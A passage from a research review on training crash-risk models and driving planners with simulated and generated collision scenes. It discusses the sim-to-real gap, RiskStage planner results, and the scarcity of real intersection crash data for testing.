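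The results of Li, Zhong and colleagues point to the second problem, because their network takes no images as input. A network trained on checkpoint scenes also takes no images, only positions, speeds and directions. Such a network avoids the visual gap, so better image processing can't help it, but it is still affected by errors in the tracking software and the full difference between simulated and real drivers.

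Generated video can hide differences between simulated and real crashes. The cars in Guan and colleagues' clips look fairly real, apart from some broken lane markings and distorted shapes, but a language model chose the paths that lead to the accident. For CrashSim, Peng and colleagues compare simulated crashes with real ones on where the cars hit each other, how quickly drivers respond and how hard they brake. It is still unclear whether a risk model trained on crashes with realistic braking would do better on real crashes.

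An experiment could separate the two causes by recreating real crashes in the simulator and training a network on them, so that the behaviour is real and the pictures are simulated. If this network did much better on real video than one trained on crashes invented for the same simulator, the difference would come from behaviour. None of the studies above includes this comparison.

Another possible remedy is to change the order of training. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe 2022 work by Schoonbeek and others in which a network first learns to process real images and then learns about collisions from simulated video. This reduces the visual gap between simulated and real scenes from the start.

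### Better planners on other generated scenes

Research on driving programs has produced more encouraging numbers, but from a different kind of test. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs recorded nuScenes drives as editable three-dimensional scenes and inserts a vehicle that threatens the recording car. It searches for a path on which the vehicle would hit the car if the car kept to its recorded movement, and keeps the scene only if some evasive manoeuvre would have avoided the crash. It then renders what the car's six cameras would have seen.

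Xie and colleagues retrained three planners on 549 generated scenes together with ordinary ones. Before retraining, the planners collided in 19.1% to 21.4% of cases on a separate test set that included 119 generated dangerous scenes. Retraining reduced these rates by 8.6% to 12.5% in relative terms, so a planner with a 20% collision rate would still collide in about 18% of cases.

The comparison planners had also trained on redrawn scenes, but without the dangerous vehicles, so the improvement comes from training with those vehicles rather than from familiarity with artificial images. The same control would suit a study of risk models.

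The dangerous training and test scenes, however, come from the same generator, as in the 2007 experiment. The planners also collided less often in the original nuScenes scenes. In a separate simulator, HUGSIM, one planner's driving score rose from 0.331 to 0.413 when a quarter of its training data were dangerous scenes. All three planners did best in HUGSIM when dangerous scenes made up a quarter or half of their training data, but they did best on the generated dangerous scenes when they trained only on dangerous scenes. The best mixture therefore depends on the test, and none of the tests contains a real crash.

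The results also provide little evidence about risk estimation. Surrounding traffic in the generated scenes follows its recorded paths and never reacts. Xie and colleagues discard threats with no known escape, so a risk model trained on their scenes would get no examples of unavoidable collisions. Discarding them is reasonable when training a planner, which can learn nothing from a crash it could not have prevented, but a risk model should give those scenes the highest scores.

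### No test on real intersection collisions

None of the studies described here trains a model on intersection scenes generated from checkpoints and tests it on real intersection collisions. Chinea and Parent's test used only simulated scenes. Zhao and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Li, Zhong and colleagues all simulate intersections, but they move the simulated cars by methods other than random checkpoints and report their results on real data for all road types together. A good average could therefore hide poor results for left turns, especially if most of the real test events are rear-end conflicts.

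Few real crash data are suitable for testing junction models. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) introduces ten sequences of real motorway crashes with exact vehicle positions, recorded by roadside cameras and laser scanners near Munich. The paper criticises DeepAccident, whose 691 accidents are simulated, for not representing realistic crashes, but ten motorway crashes can't test a model for junctions either. SHRP 2 has more crashes, but only about fifteen of the 110 that remained in GSSM's test would involve crossing or turning. If a model truly catches 80% of such crashes, a test on fifteen gives an estimate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and halving that error would take about sixty crashes.

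The 658 reconstructed crashes on which Cheng and colleagues tested evasive acceleration may be better material. They include the movements of both road users, and at least one is a side-on crash at an intersection. Anyone with a checkpoint generator could train a network on its scenes, test it on the crossing and turning crashes in the set, and compare its warnings with those of TTC and evasive acceleration. The test would also need many ordinary crossings from similar junctions, because a network that warned at every crossing would catch every crash.
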